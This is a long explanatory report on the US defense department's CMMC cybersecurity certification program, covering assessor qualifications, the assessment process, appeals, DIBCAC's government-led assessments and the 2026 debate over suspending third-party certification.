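Before the move, the Cyber AB authorized assessment companies and its own subsidiary certified the people those companies needed to hire. Separate organizations now hold these powers, but the separation is incomplete because the Cyber AB authorized ISACA to act as the CAICO and must still make sure that it complies with ISO/IEC 17024. ISACA also has a commercial interest in how people become assessors. A CCA needs a recognized professional qualification, and ISACA points out that two of the certifications it sells, one for auditors and one for security managers, count. But DoD decides which qualifications count, so ISACA cannot change the list to favor its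 own products.

### How a person becomes an assessor

Everyone starts as a CCP. The candidate takes a course, passes an exam and applies for the certificate. ISACA then checks the candidate's experience and sends the details to the Cyber AB, which begins the background check. A candidate therefore finishes the course and exam before learning the result of the background check.

The background check is a Tier 3 investigation. It uses the government's questionnaire for national security positions, but passing it does not give the person a security clearance. People who are not eligible for it must pass a check that DoD considers equivalent.

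The Code of Federal Regulations' *CMMC Certified Professional (CCP)* describes the role mainly as advising companies, so many CCPs may work as consultants and never join an assessment. The Cyber AB lets those who do join one verify only the Level 1 practices, which account for 17 of the 110 Level 2 requirements, and a CCA must make the final decision on those.

To become a CCA, a CCP must take a second course and a second exam and meet the minimum requirements in the Code of Federal Regulations' *CMMC Certified Assessor (CCA)*. A lead CCA needs much more experience.

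| Requirement | CCA | Lead CCA |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity experience | 3 years | 5 years |
| Assessment or audit experience | 1 year | 3 years |
| Management experience | None | 5 years |
| Recognized professional qualification | At least one, at DoD's intermediate level | At least one, at DoD's advanced level |

The qualification has to match the job of "security control assessor" in DoD's cybersecurity workforce. Certificates last three years. Some people had passed the exams without meeting the experience requirements, and The Cyber AB (2024) warned them that they would not count as certified under the new rule until they did. By December 2025, 290 of the 633 CCAs had the lead designation, according to GAO.

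One year of audit experience is not much for an assessor who may decide whether a company can bid for defense work. The lead assessor's three years partly make up for this, but the rule does not require any of the experience to involve the 110 requirements or manufacturers. An assessor whose experience is in bank audits could meet the minimum and be assigned to judge how a machine shop protects a milling machine.

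Instructors need a CCP or CCA certificate for the course they teach. They may serve on assessment teams but may not work as CMMC consultants while they teach. Certified instructors also may not help write the exams.

### Before the assessment begins

The Cyber AB publishes the CMMC Assessment Process (CAP), a manual that the program office reviews and approves. C3PAOs and their CCAs must follow it, and C3PAOs must do so to become accredited. *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification CMMC Assessment Process Version 2.0* (Roza, 2024) gives the manual's purpose as "the consistency and integrity" of Level 2 certification assessments.

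Version 2.0 of the manual came out in December 2024. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Updates Coming to the CMMC Level 2 Procedural Guide in December* (2025) reported that the Cyber AB's chief executive planned an update for December 2025 to align it with the contract rule. In August 2025, the Cyber AB set up a council of C3PAO owners and executives to advise it on problems with the process.

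Suppose the machine shop with six computers in its enclave wants a certificate for them and approaches a C3PAO. Before assessment work starts, the two sides confirm exactly which company or part of a company the certificate will cover, agree on the outline of the assessment, and deal with any conflicts of interest. For example, a C3PAO employee who had helped the shop prepare in the past three years could not take part. The two sides then sign a contract.

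In the first of the CAP's four phases, the assessors read the shop's system security plan and check the assessment scope. This is their first chance to question where the shop has drawn its boundary. If the plan omits a backup server that holds copies of the drawings, the assessors should catch the omission here.

The team also judges whether the shop is ready. This protects the shop as well as DoD, because a full assessment would waste the shop's money if its plan were outdated or its policies half-finished. The assessors have to be careful when discussing gaps, since explaining how to fix one can turn into consulting.

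The C3PAO fills in a pre-assessment form and uploads its planning material to the CMMC version of eMASS, a government database for security assessments. The DoD CIO's *CMMC eMASS* briefing refers C3PAOs to standard templates for this upload and for the final results. DoD can therefore learn of an assessment before it takes place.

Because the team needs two CCAs and the quality reviewer must be a third, even a six-computer network takes three certified people.

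### Checking the requirements

The second phase opens with a meeting where the team and the shop go over the plan. The team then works through the requirements and meets the shop's staff each day to review progress and problems. It also checks how the shop divides responsibility for the requirements with outside providers, such as the firm that hosts its email.

Red River's *What Does the CMMC Assessment Process Look Like, From Beginning to End?* lists three methods that assessors use: examine, interview and test. Assessors examine documents, settings and records. They interview staff to find out whether they know and follow the documented procedures. To test a control, they have it operated while they watch, to see whether it does what the company expects.

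The methods are easiest to follow in a single requirement. One of the 110 tells companies to disable accounts after a defined period of inactivity, so that an intruder cannot use a login that nobody is watching. The company has to satisfy two objectives: it must have set the period, and it must actually disable accounts when the period runs out. An assessor at the shop might proceed as follows:

- Examine the account policy to find the number of days, say 90, and compare it with a list of accounts and their last logins.
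- Interview the administrator about what happens when a machinist goes on long leave.
- Test the control by choosing an account that has been idle for more than 90 days and trying to log in with it.

If the login works, the shop has not met the requirement. It also falls short if its policy doesn't give a number of days, even if the administrator closes dead accounts every month and none remain. The Inspector General's auditors read the requirement this way and applied it even to a company with two employees. They also applied it to group accounts, where several people share one password, so a shared login for the milling machine could matter as much as the owner's.

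The CCAs then decide whether the shop has met the requirement. For every objective the shop fails, they must write down why the evidence is not good enough, which gives the shop something specific to fix or dispute. The account requirement is worth one point, so the shop could defer it in a plan of action.

DoD's chief information officer can accept a different security measure as equally effective, or agree that a requirement does not apply to a company. If the company's security plan includes a decision accepting an alternative measure, and its systems have not changed since that decision, the assessor must mark the requirement as met, even if he or she disagrees.

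Assessors may look at the drawings and logs on the shop's own systems, but the rule also requires them to keep assessment notes and reports only on equipment that their C3PAO supplies and DIBCAC has assessed, not on personal laptops or in private cloud accounts. Without this requirement, a C3PAO with many defense clients could become an easier target than any of them, because its files describe each client's weaknesses.

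### Review, upload and certificate

In the third phase, the team compiles its results, and the quality reviewer must check that the data are accurate and complete before the upload. The C3PAO must also observe the team's conduct as part of its quality reviews. A reviewer who read only the final report would probably not notice that an assessor had skipped the interviews.

The team presents its findings to the shop at a closing meeting. The shop may still produce new evidence on a failed requirement within the ten business days the rule allows, but only if this does not weaken a requirement it has already met. For instance, it could not solve an access problem by giving everyone administrator rights.

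The C3PAO then uploads the results to eMASS, which passes them automatically to SPRS. The upload includes the result for every objective, the names of the assessors, and the version of the security plan they used.

It also lists the evidence files with a hash for each one, which is a short code that a program calculates from the file's contents. Changing even one character of the file gives a different code. The shop keeps the files, and DoD receives only the codes. If DoD later investigates, it can recalculate the codes to find out whether anyone has altered the evidence since the assessment.

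This is far more than DoD learns from a self-assessment. A company that assesses itself at Level 2 enters its overall score, its scope, and whether it has a plan of action, but it does not have to submit a result for each objective or a list of hashed evidence. Because of the suspension, DoD loses both an independent opinion and the detailed data that could have shown which requirements contractors fail most often, except from companies that get certified voluntarily.

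In the fourth phase, the C3PAO issues the certificate. It lists the company, the C3PAO, the level, the date, a number unique to the assessment, and the government's identification codes for the businesses or sites whose systems were assessed. A buyer can use these codes to check that the certificate covers the part of the company doing the work. If the company has a plan of action, it may use a different C3PAO for the closeout.

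Under the rule, a C3PAO can issue the certificate without first getting a DoD official's approval. DoD sees the results and can investigate afterward, but a private company's decision is usually enough to make a contractor eligible for work that requires a Level 2 certificate.

### Appeals

A contractor that disagrees with a result appeals first to the C3PAO that produced it. A quality assurance reviewer manages the appeal, and in a small C3PAO this may be the same person who approved the results before the upload. That weakens the first stage, because the reviewer would have to admit missing an error to uphold the appeal. Either side can then take the dispute to the Cyber AB, whose decision is final. The C3PAO must record the appeal and its outcome in eMASS, where DoD can see them.

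The program office can review the Cyber AB's decisions, but the rule does not give contractors a right to demand a review. The rule also states that the CMMC program creates no rights enforceable in court against the government. It sets no deadline for a contractor's appeal against a C3PAO.

A Level 3 contractor that disputes DIBCAC's findings has 21 days to write to DIBCAC, where a quality assurance team considers the case. A C3PAO or the Cyber AB can use the same process to dispute an assessment of its own systems. If the CAICO refuses someone a certificate, that person can appeal within the CAICO.

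Appeals are likely to correct only assessments that were too harsh, because a contractor that gets a certificate it does not deserve has no reason to complain, and neither does the C3PAO that issued it. To find undeserved certificates, DoD has to rely on its own investigations, which a report from the Cyber AB or another C3PAO may prompt.

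## Government-led assessments by DIBCAC

The Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Assessment Center (DIBCAC) is DoD's own team of cybersecurity assessors. It assesses contractors on the most critical programs, private companies that want to become C3PAOs, and other contractors that DoD selects. DIBCAC is part of the Defense Contract Management Agency (DCMA), which oversees contracts after DoD signs them and checks that companies deliver what they promised. DIBCAC (2020) put DCMA's workload at 1,000 new contracts and $650 million in authorized payments a day.

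### How the center began

Starting in 2016, DCMA checked compliance with DoD's cybersecurity clause one contract at a time, even when a company ran many contracts on one network. It began to assess whole companies instead after Ellen Lord, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, clarified the agency's role in a February 2019 memorandum. In *Building a cybersecurity assessment capability*, Tremblay (2019) describes the team that assembled that June as a small group of volunteers, mostly on 120-day assignments, who were to write the procedures and training and carry out the first assessments.

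Darren King, the interim lead, told Tremblay that much CUI was too easy to get, and that someone who gathered enough of it could learn more about US defense capabilities than DoD wanted them to know. One drawing of a missile fin may reveal little, but drawings from 20 suppliers might show most of the missile.

The center was scoring companies by early 2020, months before CMMC was due to appear in contracts (Doubleday, 2020, *Pentagon already scoring some contractors on cybersecurity via new assessment center*). According to DCMA, the center also joined the government team that set up CMMC and devised a way to assess companies remotely during the COVID-19 pandemic.

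DIBCAC now has several kinds of assessment to carry out.

| Assessment | Who undergoes it | What DIBCAC checks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | Contractors with CUI that DoD selects | The documents behind the company's own score | A score in SPRS |
| High | Contractors with CUI that DoD selects | Whether the company has put the 110 requirements into practice | A score in SPRS |
| Level 2, for bodies that run CMMC | The Cyber AB and every candidate C3PAO | The 110 requirements on the body's own systems | Pass or fail |
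| Level 3 | Contractors with critical CUI | The 24 extra requirements, with limited rechecks of Level 2 | Level 3 status |

### Medium and high assessments

The medium and high assessments are older than CMMC and are based on a separate contract clause. Their names refer to how much confidence DoD can have in the score. In a medium assessment, DIBCAC reads the company's security plan and self-assessment and questions the company about them. In a high assessment, it also has the company demonstrate its controls. A medium assessment should reveal if the machine shop's plan has no rule on idle accounts, but DIBCAC would probably need a high assessment to find out that the plan has a good rule nobody follows.

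Contractors had until December 31, 2017, to implement the 110 requirements, according to King, in *DCMA Contributes to Cybersecurity Through DIBCAC*. Nearly five years after that deadline, Henderson and Spence (2022), in *Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Assessment Center (DIBCAC)*, listed the ten requirements that companies most often failed:

1. Federally validated encryption
2. Multifactor authentication
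3. Finding and fixing system flaws
4. Periodic risk assessments
5. Vulnerability scans
6. Reviewing which events the system logs
7. Alerts when logging fails
8. Reviewing and analyzing the logs
9. Testing the company's response to an incident
10. Keeping a baseline configuration, which is a record of how each system should be set up

Under the scoring rules that CMMC later adopted, failing any one of items 2, 3, 4, 5, 8 or 10 would keep a company from getting even conditional Level 2 status. DIBCAC did not assess a random sample of contractors, so the ranking may not hold for the whole industry.

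### Joint surveillance assessments

By October 2022 DIBCAC was also running "joint surveillance" assessments with C3PAOs. No C3PAO could issue a CMMC certificate yet, because the program rule would not take effect for another two years. A contractor that wanted an early start could volunteer and hire an authorized C3PAO. The C3PAO's team assessed the contractor against the 110 requirements with DIBCAC's involvement, and DoD recorded the result as a high assessment. This let private assessors practice on real contractors while a government team could still correct them.

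Section 170.20 of the program rule let some of these results count toward CMMC. A company received final Level 2 status, equivalent to a C3PAO certificate, if it had scored a perfect 110 on a high assessment completed before the rule took effect and had no open plan of action. The assessment also had to follow CMMC's rules on scope. High assessments that DIBCAC had carried out alone qualified on the same terms. DIBCAC identified the eligible companies and checked that SPRS showed their new status, and each company had to add the usual affirmation.

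A converted status lasts three years from the date of the original assessment. If the machine shop scored 110 in a joint assessment on March 1, 2023, its status lasted until March 1, 2026. More than 21 months of that period had passed before the rule took effect. The last of these statuses will expire in December 2027.

The terms were harsh on early volunteers that narrowly missed a perfect score. A company with 109 points got no CMMC status from its joint assessment, while one that waited for the rule could get conditional status with 88. DoD had some reason to be strict, since it was accepting assessments done before the final rule existed.

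### Assessing the assessors

A candidate C3PAO must also meet all 110 requirements to pass DIBCAC's assessment, whereas a contractor could put many one-point items into a plan of action. The stricter standard makes sense because a C3PAO will hold records of many contractors' weaknesses.

Auditors from the DoD Inspector General accompanied DIBCAC on three of these assessments in early 2024. The assessors read each candidate's policies and plans, interviewed its network and system administrators, and compared what they found with the plans and the NIST standard. DIBCAC had scheduled a fourth assessment for that quarter, but it told the CMMC program office that the candidate had misinterpreted the requirements and was not ready, and the program office agreed.

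Candidates that rely on cloud services have to show which requirements the cloud provider meets. One candidate complained to DoD's hotline that DIBCAC had told it to download a provider's restricted security documents to its own network, in breach of the agreement governing them. The auditors found no evidence that DIBCAC had given this instruction. DIBCAC had asked for a list of the provider's responsibilities and pointed the candidate to guidance with sample templates.

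Each DIBCAC team includes a quality assurance official. In November 2024, after the auditors had disputed two of its judgments, DIBCAC said it was also planning a separate position to review or observe a sample of C3PAO assessments as they took place. This would be a stronger safeguard than the team's own official because the new reviewer would not belong to the team under review.

### A Level 3 assessment

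To apply for a Level 3 assessment, a company sends DIBCAC a request that identifies its final Level 2 certificate from a C3PAO. DIBCAC confirms the certificate before scheduling the assessment. The certificate must cover every system in the Level 3 scope, but it can cover other systems too. For example, a missile manufacturer might have a Level 2 certificate for its whole engineering network and seek Level 3 only for the enclave that holds its guidance designs.

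DIBCAC then assesses the 24 extra requirements, using the same mix of documents, interviews and tests as a C3PAO. They demand more active defense than Level 2 does, as four of them illustrate:

- The company must hunt for intruders that its existing defenses have missed. An assessor could ask for the records of a recent hunt, including what the staff looked for, which systems they searched and what they did about anything suspicious. A company that only waits for its antivirus software to raise an alarm would fail.
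- Automated tools must detect equipment that is unauthorized or wrongly configured, and the company must then remove or quarantine it. An assessor could ask to see what happens when someone connects a laptop with its firewall turned off.
- The company must verify that its security-critical software is genuine, for instance by checking a cryptographic signature. If an attacker altered an update for the firewall, the signature would no longer match.
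- If adverse information emerges about someone with access to CUI, the company must protect the systems that person can reach. An assessor might ask the personnel office how it would tell the system administrators, and how soon they would act.

Some Level 3 requirements, such as threat hunting, are harder to judge than a password setting because two competent specialists could disagree about whether a hunt was thorough. *DIBCAC training strengthens defense industrial base* (Szoke, 2026) describes a week-long training event where assessors worked through interactive threat-hunting scenarios and cloud providers briefed them on the services that contractors commonly use. One specialist called the Level 3 material "complex and arduous", and DCMA's managers stressed the need for consistent results.

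During a Level 3 assessment, DIBCAC can recheck Level 2 requirements rather than rely on the company's Level 2 certificate. It can make these limited checks on equipment such as factory machines, even if the C3PAO has already assessed that equipment to the stricter Level 3 standard. If DIBCAC finds a Level 2 requirement unmet, it can pause the assessment so that the company can fix the problem, put the assessment on hold or end it immediately. Level 3 therefore gives DoD a small check on C3PAOs as well as contractors. DoD estimated in the 2024 rule that only about 1,500 companies would need Level 3, so this check covers few certificates.

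### Staff and output

In June 2019 DCMA was advertising DIBCAC's first 46 permanent posts and planned to expand the center to 274 people, according to Tremblay. DCMA's April 2026 account of the training event does not include a current headcount or the number of assessments per year. Neither that account nor GAO's March 2026 audit gives the number of companies that hold Level 3 certificates, though the audit gives exact counts of C3PAOs and certified assessors.

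In the April article, DIBCAC's director, Nick DelRosso, called the center's assessments "a gate" that contractors on the most critical systems must pass before an award. DIBCAC has probably issued few Level 3 certificates, though, because Phase I of the rollout did not provide for Level 3 requirements in contracts and DoD suspended Phase II before it began. Any company certified by then had most likely sought the certificate early to be ready for later contracts.

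The Cyber AB had authorized 48 C3PAOs by September 2023 and 92 by December 2025, when another 14 companies had passed DIBCAC's assessment and were awaiting authorization. These figures suggest that DIBCAC passed about 58 C3PAO candidates in 27 months, or roughly two a month. The estimate leaves out candidates that failed and C3PAOs that left the program, and some of the 58 may have passed before the period began.

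In December 2025, 14 more candidates were waiting for DIBCAC to assess them, about seven months of work at a pace of about two a month. DIBCAC must also reassess each C3PAO every three years. For 92 C3PAOs, that means about 30 reassessments a year, slightly more than the estimated annual number of new passes. DIBCAC was also preparing for Level 3.

### The appeal that had no procedure

Candidate C3PAOs had no formal way to challenge their results when DIBCAC began assessing them. After a complaint to the DoD hotline, the Inspector General reconstructed the events of the case that exposed this gap.

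In August 2022, DIBCAC told a candidate that its assessment would begin on December 5 and sent a link to the assessment guide. On December 15, six days after the assessment ended, DIBCAC reported that the candidate had not adequately implemented 23 of the 110 requirements. It issued the final results on January 23, 2023, with an explanation for each failure. For example, it marked the requirement to fix vulnerabilities in line with risk assessments as unmet because the candidate had never carried out the necessary assessments.

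On March 1 the candidate asked how to appeal. DIBCAC had no procedure, so it improvised one by email and asked for an explanation and supporting documents for each disputed finding. On March 22 the candidate sent a list of objections but no documents. DIBCAC reviewed the list anyway and replied on April 24 that there was not enough evidence to change the result.

The hotline complaint, filed on May 11, alleged that DIBCAC had no appeals process and had not provided the guide, reviewed all the candidate's documents or explained its findings. The auditors upheld the first claim and rejected the others. They made no recommendation because DIBCAC had adopted a formal appeals procedure on November 21, 2023.

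The candidate's evidence was weak, so a formal appeals procedure probably would not have changed the result. But the candidate had to wait for instructions that should have existed before the assessment, and the assessment team it was challenging handled the correspondence. Appeals now go to a quality assurance team, though DIBCAC still decides them internally.

### What the suspension left DIBCAC to do

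According to CSIS's *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, the July 2026 suspension removed DIBCAC's main future task under CMMC, the regular Level 3 assessments due to begin in November 2027.

Pillsbury's *DoD CMMC Phase II* says DoD still plans to enforce the 110 requirements through self-assessments and "select government-led assessments", without specifying how many. The government-led ones will probably be medium or high assessments, because DIBCAC can conduct those even when a contract doesn't require CMMC certification. Summit 7's podcast *The DoD Said This Was Out of Scope* (2026) said in July that DIBCAC was continuing to assess critical suppliers. That is consistent with DoD's plan, but Summit 7 sells CMMC services and the podcast gives no figures.

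DIBCAC also still assesses C3PAOs, because the program rule requires it and contractors can still get certified voluntarily. Fewer companies may apply to become C3PAOs while no new contract requires their certificates, which could free some DIBCAC assessors to visit contractors.

Even so, DIBCAC could check only a small share of the companies that C3PAOs were meant to cover. DoD had expected more than 76,000 companies to need a C3PAO certificate eventually. At 1,000 assessments a year, DIBCAC would need about 76 years to assess each of them once. Its assessments can therefore work only as spot checks, but they may still discourage a company from inflating its score if it thinks a visit is likely enough.

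DIBCAC's assessments are also open to one of DoD's own objections to CMMC. In September 2026 DoD's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, said that DoD wanted to move away from "point-in-time assessments" and that "compliance doesn't equal security", as Harper reported. DIBCAC gave its motto as "Security through compliance" in its 2020 briefing, and a high assessment also describes a company's systems only as they were when the assessors visited.

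## Three positions on who should check contractors' security

DIBCAC can visit only a small share of the contractors that hold CUI. For the rest, DoD has to use private assessors, accept the contractors' own word, or find another way to learn whether their systems are secure. Until July 2026, DoD's policy was to use private assessors. The Cyber AB, many assessment companies and the official who started CMMC still want an assessor to certify a company before it wins a contract. DoD's current leaders, the Small Business Administration (SBA) and many small firms want relief from that requirement. Some people on both sides also want other checks, such as government spot checks, continuous monitoring or simulated attacks. Nearly all of these groups and people have money or an official goal at stake.

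### Certification before award

The Cyber AB (2026) made the fullest case for certification in a response to DoD from its chief executive, Matt Travis. Travis argues that DoD has only three options: self-assessment, government inspection and third-party certification. He concludes that only certification is workable because, in his view, self-assessment has already failed and DoD could not build an inspection team large enough for the whole industry.

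Travis has good evidence that self-assessment is unreliable. CSIS, a Washington think tank, cites a 2022 review of ten research contractors by DoD's Inspector General, which found that all ten had violated the NIST standards. That is a small sample, but DoD had reached the same view. When it proposed the program rule in 2023, it said it had developed CMMC to move away from "self-attestation". Eric Rockwell, who runs the assessment company CMMC One, told Alspach (2026), in *CMMC*, that "everybody was falsely reporting a perfect score". Rockwell gave no figures, and "everybody" is surely too strong.

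The Cyber AB must meet the 110 requirements too, and Travis admits that its self-assessments were less rigorous than the practice assessment it later paid for and DIBCAC's official one. He blames this partly on a conflict of interest inside any company, because IT staff who report a gap to their bosses may be reporting their own failure. At the machine shop, the administrator who scores the requirement on idle accounts is probably the person who forgot to close them.

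Supporters of certification also argue that CMMC only adds checks on security requirements that already existed. Katie Arrington, who started CMMC at DoD in 2019, has made this point bluntly. In June 2025, as DoD's acting chief information officer, she told contractors who called CMMC too hard that "what you're saying is you're noncompliant", according to MeriTalk's *DoD's Arrington Stop Complaining About CMMC*. Asked in 2026 when companies should become compliant, she suggested "2017 when it was required by law" (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Katie Arrington on When DIB Organizations Should Get CMMC Certified*).

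This is a strong answer to a company that has held CUI for years and never installed the controls, but a weaker one to a company that has never done defense work, which had no such duty in 2017 and now has to pay for the controls and the assessment together. DoD most wants to attract these newcomers. The argument also does not address a group that CSIS describes, subcontractors whose current work does not involve CUI but whose prime contractors demand Level 2 because they might need to share CUI later.

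A third argument is about fairness between competitors. Suppose two machine shops bid for the same fixed-price contract. One has paid for encryption, monitoring and training, and has to recover the money through its price. The other has done little, so it can bid lower, but it gives itself the same score. The contracting officer sees identical results in SPRS, whereas an assessor would find the difference in their security.

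But certification also creates an unfairness for newcomers. CSIS says a company seeking its first defense award may have to finance new systems and an assessment before it can compete, while established contractors already have compliant networks. *DoD shepherds CMMC through Trump deregulatory initiative* (Federal News Network, 2025) reports that Stacy Bostjanick, a DoD official who worked on CMMC, expected contractors to pass their compliance costs on to the government. A company can do that only after it wins a contract.

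Travis replies that small firms can comply. He writes that about 80 percent of C3PAOs are small businesses and that they have met the same 110 requirements without much complaint. This comparison makes his case look stronger than it is. The Cyber AB counts these firms as small under the size standard for computer services, so most have security expertise, and few are likely to have manufacturing equipment to protect. The roughly 2,000 contractors that already hold Level 2 certificates are better evidence, although companies that volunteer early probably find compliance easiest.

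The people who make this case stand to gain from it. C3PAOs sell the assessments, and the Cyber AB depends on fees from C3PAOs. Rockwell told Alspach that building an assessment company had taken a "huge investment" that might not pay off. Travis wants DoD to guarantee that existing certificates will keep their value under any new rules, and warns that the assessment industry could not survive another long pause without that guarantee. Arrington left DoD and is now chief information officer at a defense supplier. MITRE (2024), a nonprofit research organization that also supports independent audits, helped NIST write the security standards and DoD design CMMC.

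Independent assessment also has supporters with less of a financial interest in it. George Mason University's *CMMC Phase 2 Delay* (2026), an academic commentary, points out that a self-assessment is not the same as independent checking. David Berteau, a former president of the Professional Services Council, which represents government contractors, was frustrated by the return to self-assessment. "In 10 years, we haven't made any progress," he told Washington Technology (*CMMC suspension caught industry off guard, but the reasons did not*, 2026).

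Few defenders want to keep the program unchanged. Arrington, in Nextgov's *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (2026), would keep the requirements but thinks DoD applies them to the wrong companies. Two subcontractors doing nearly identical work can face different assessments because officials decide manually what counts as CUI. Arrington suggests that AI could flag likely CUI in contract documents, with a contracting official making the final decision, and that the SBA could lend small firms money for security. *RFI Response* (2026), from the assessment company Schellman, urges DoD to keep the program but cut "duplicate proof" and the "all-or-nothing cliff".

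Travis would let a C3PAO send two certified assessors instead of three (counting the quality reviewer) to a small, well-organized company. He would replace the months-long government background investigation of assessors with a commercial one, since contractors' own employees handle CUI without the government investigation. He would also have assessors give a company credit for requirements that another accredited certification already covers. Travis concedes that none of this would "drastically reduce costs", because most of the money goes on meeting the standard. For larger savings, he points to tax credits, grants, or a secure system run by the government or a prime contractor where small firms could work with CUI. He also suggests that DoD could abolish Level 1. C3PAOs would lose no business, because companies assess themselves at that level.

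### Suspension and relief

Kirsten Davies, DoD's chief information officer, argues that the country needs more defense suppliers quickly and that CMMC drives them away. *DOD's Cyber Certification Pause May Heighten FCA Risks* (Ramish and Prince, 2026) quotes the suspension memorandum, in which Davies called the program "structurally incompatible" with DoD's need to expand its industrial base. This objection is stronger than a complaint about high fees. If DoD needs thousands of new manufacturers to make drones or missiles, even a reasonable assessment may delay them when speed matters most.

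Michael Duffey, the under secretary who oversees DoD's purchasing, made the same case at the announcement, saying that companies could not build fast enough while "drowning in peacetime paperwork" (Lopez, 2026, *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements*, a DoD news article). He expected the suspension to keep companies from having to leave the defense market. Davies added that there were too few assessors to do the evaluations needed by November.

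The SBA supplied much of the evidence on cost. Its administrator, Kelly Loeffler, said that more than 100,000 small businesses were affected and that compliance could cost up to $600,000, according to GovConWire's *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements* (2026). DoD expected only about 76,000 companies of any size to need a C3PAO certificate, so the 100,000 probably include many that would have assessed themselves anyway. The cost figure covers the security controls as well as the assessment, as CSIS explains.

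SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) attributes the suspension to government research suggesting that many businesses would leave defense work. That claim is plausible, since a company that earns a small part of its income from DoD may decide that the work is not worth the trouble. But neither Davies nor Duffey said in the DoD announcement how many companies had left or planned to, and without that number nobody can weigh the loss of suppliers against the loss of information.

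Service providers who work with small contractors describe the same pressure. John Hill, whose company TechSage Solutions sells IT services, told Alspach that many smaller contractors "simply can't afford to do it". The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of companies that sell commercial products and services to the government, backed the pause in *Reforming CMMC and Reducing Compliance Burden for the DIB* (2026), citing rising costs and too few C3PAOs. Redspin's *Reforming CMMC RFI* also backed the pause, even though Redspin sells CMMC preparation and assessment support. The company agrees with DoD that the certification model cannot serve more than 100,000 companies.

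The other argument for the suspension is that DoD has removed only an expensive way to prove compliance, leaving contractors' security duties in place and backed by the threat of False Claims Act damages.

DoD's chief information office apparently thinks this threat is enough. Hive Systems' *Update on the CMMC Pause* (2026) lists five reasons for the suspension that the office gave the Cyber AB, which passed them on at a meeting of C3PAOs:

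- Nobody can say clearly what counts as CUI.
- CMMC neglects factory equipment and the ability to keep production going.
- The NIST standard is out of date.
- The program concentrates too much on compliance.
- The threat of False Claims Act cases makes outside certification unnecessary.

Two organizations that oppose parts of the list made it public, so the wording may not be DoD's. Hive Systems, which performs CMMC assessments, accepts much of the criticism. It agrees that the standard is dated and that officials often mark whole documents as CUI when only a few paragraphs are sensitive, which can push a small supplier of one component into a full assessment.

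Only the last two reasons bear directly on who should check contractors' security. If the NIST standard is out of date, a self-assessment against it is out of date too. If officials mark CUI badly, contractors that score themselves will also draw the wrong boundaries, and nobody will correct them. If these problems exist, an outdated standard and bad marking are good reasons to reform the requirements or to delay a new mandate until DoD has fixed them, but not to prefer self-assessment.

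Hive Systems replies that the threat of False Claims Act suits has existed since 2017 and did not work. It notes that only about 1,800 of roughly 80,000 companies have obtained certificates, but that is weak support, because a company can meet the requirements without paying for a certificate that no contract demands. In a more revealing case, Washington Technology reports that the contractor Logzone paid roughly $500,000 in a June 2026 settlement to resolve allegations over a nearly perfect self-assessment score. The law did punish an inflated score, but only after a DoD audit found it wildly inaccurate, so the threat depends on somebody checking the scores or an insider reporting false ones.

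Davies and Duffey also have interests, though they have no financial stake in the program. Their department wants weapons sooner, and Loeffler's agency exists to help small businesses. The firms that asked for relief would save money if they got it.

### A different kind of check

Davies wants continuous checks that keep up with the threat, Harper reported, and does not defend self-assessment as a permanent answer. In September 2026, Davies told an industry conference that assessors had asked how DoD would prove that contractors were following federal policy, and acknowledged that DoD still had to solve this problem. DoD has not published a design for continuous checks. The proposals so far fall well short of a complete replacement, and they come from people who disagree about certification.

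Government spot checks are the closest of the three to current practice, since DIBCAC already carries them out. Contractors pay nothing until DoD checks them, and the assessor does not depend on them for fees. The weakness is that checks may be too rare to deter cheating. Suppose a company can save $100,000 by inflating its score and would pay $500,000 if caught, about what Logzone paid. Cheating would save it money on average unless the chance of being caught was above one in five. If DIBCAC made 1,000 random visits a year among 76,000 companies, the chance of a visit over three years would be about 4 percent.

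DoD could raise those odds by targeting companies with suspicious scores or especially valuable information, and whistleblowers raise them further. Lower odds would also be enough to deter a company that feared losing its contracts. Even so, spot checks at close to the present scale would probably deter only companies that already had a lot to lose.

Continuous monitoring would address a different weakness, the three-year gap between assessments. Software on each computer can report whether its firewall is off or an update is missing, and a monitoring service can watch the logs for signs of an intruder. Travis supports this and proposes lighter assessments or reporting for companies that monitor themselves well. He does not propose replacing the assessor with monitoring.

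There are good reasons to keep some human checking. Software can detect that the machine shop's server lacks an update, but not whether anyone escorts visitors past the screens. It also monitors only the computers connected to it. If the estimator has emailed a drawing to the sales office, a monitor inside the enclave may still report no problems. DoD would also have to decide who receives the data, because a central record of thousands of contractors' weaknesses would be an attractive target.

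Travis pairs monitoring with "delta" assessments, which would cover only what has changed since the last assessment. He writes that a certified company currently has to hire a C3PAO for another complete assessment when it makes a significant change to its network. A company may therefore put off replacing an aging server with a safer one. A delta assessment would check the new server but not the unchanged visitor log. Travis thinks DoD would have to amend the program rule to allow this.

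Active testing goes further than either, because a hired expert tries to get in through an idle account rather than asking whether the shop has a policy on them. DoD already requires yearly penetration tests at Level 3, and Travis would extend some form of them to the wider program, along with real exercises in restoring systems from backups. A successful break-in is hard to dispute, but a failed attempt proves less, since the tester may only have run out of time or skill. Travis warns that testing would add another expense unless the government helped to pay, and suggests a list of approved testers at shared or controlled prices.

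PreVeil, a company whose software protects CUI for more than 3,000 small and medium-sized contractors, proposes a compromise between self-assessment and certification. Contractors would upload their evidence and an executive would sign for it. AI would evaluate the evidence, and C3PAOs and DIBCAC would examine a sample. The limited number of assessors could then cover many more companies, and contractors would find it harder to invent a score if they had to support it with files. But an assessor who sees only uploaded files cannot discover computers that the company left out. PreVeil would also benefit from rules that let small firms prove compliance through software.

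### What DoD asked and what it heard

On the day of the suspension, DoD issued a request for information (RFI), a formal invitation to comment, with a deadline of August 14. Davis Wright Tremaine gives its title as "Reforming CMMC and Reducing Compliance Burden for the Defense Industrial Base". The seven questions asked respondents to:

1. Name their five most prohibitive costs, burdens or operational challenges.
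2. Identify the controls that reduce risk most.
3. Identify the controls that cost most for the least improvement in security.
4. Describe the commercial security products and services they use.
5. Explain their difficulties with self-assessment, and whether it improves their security or only satisfies the rules.
6. Propose changes that would "drastically reduce costs" without weakening the protection of federal data.
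7. Propose changes that would make them more resilient to attack.

None of the questions was directly about who should check compliance. The SBA Office of Advocacy's notice of the questions shows that their wording also invited complaints about cost. On Summit 7's podcast, the hosts saw a tension between DoD's aims of reducing the burden on contractors and making their office and factory systems more resilient.

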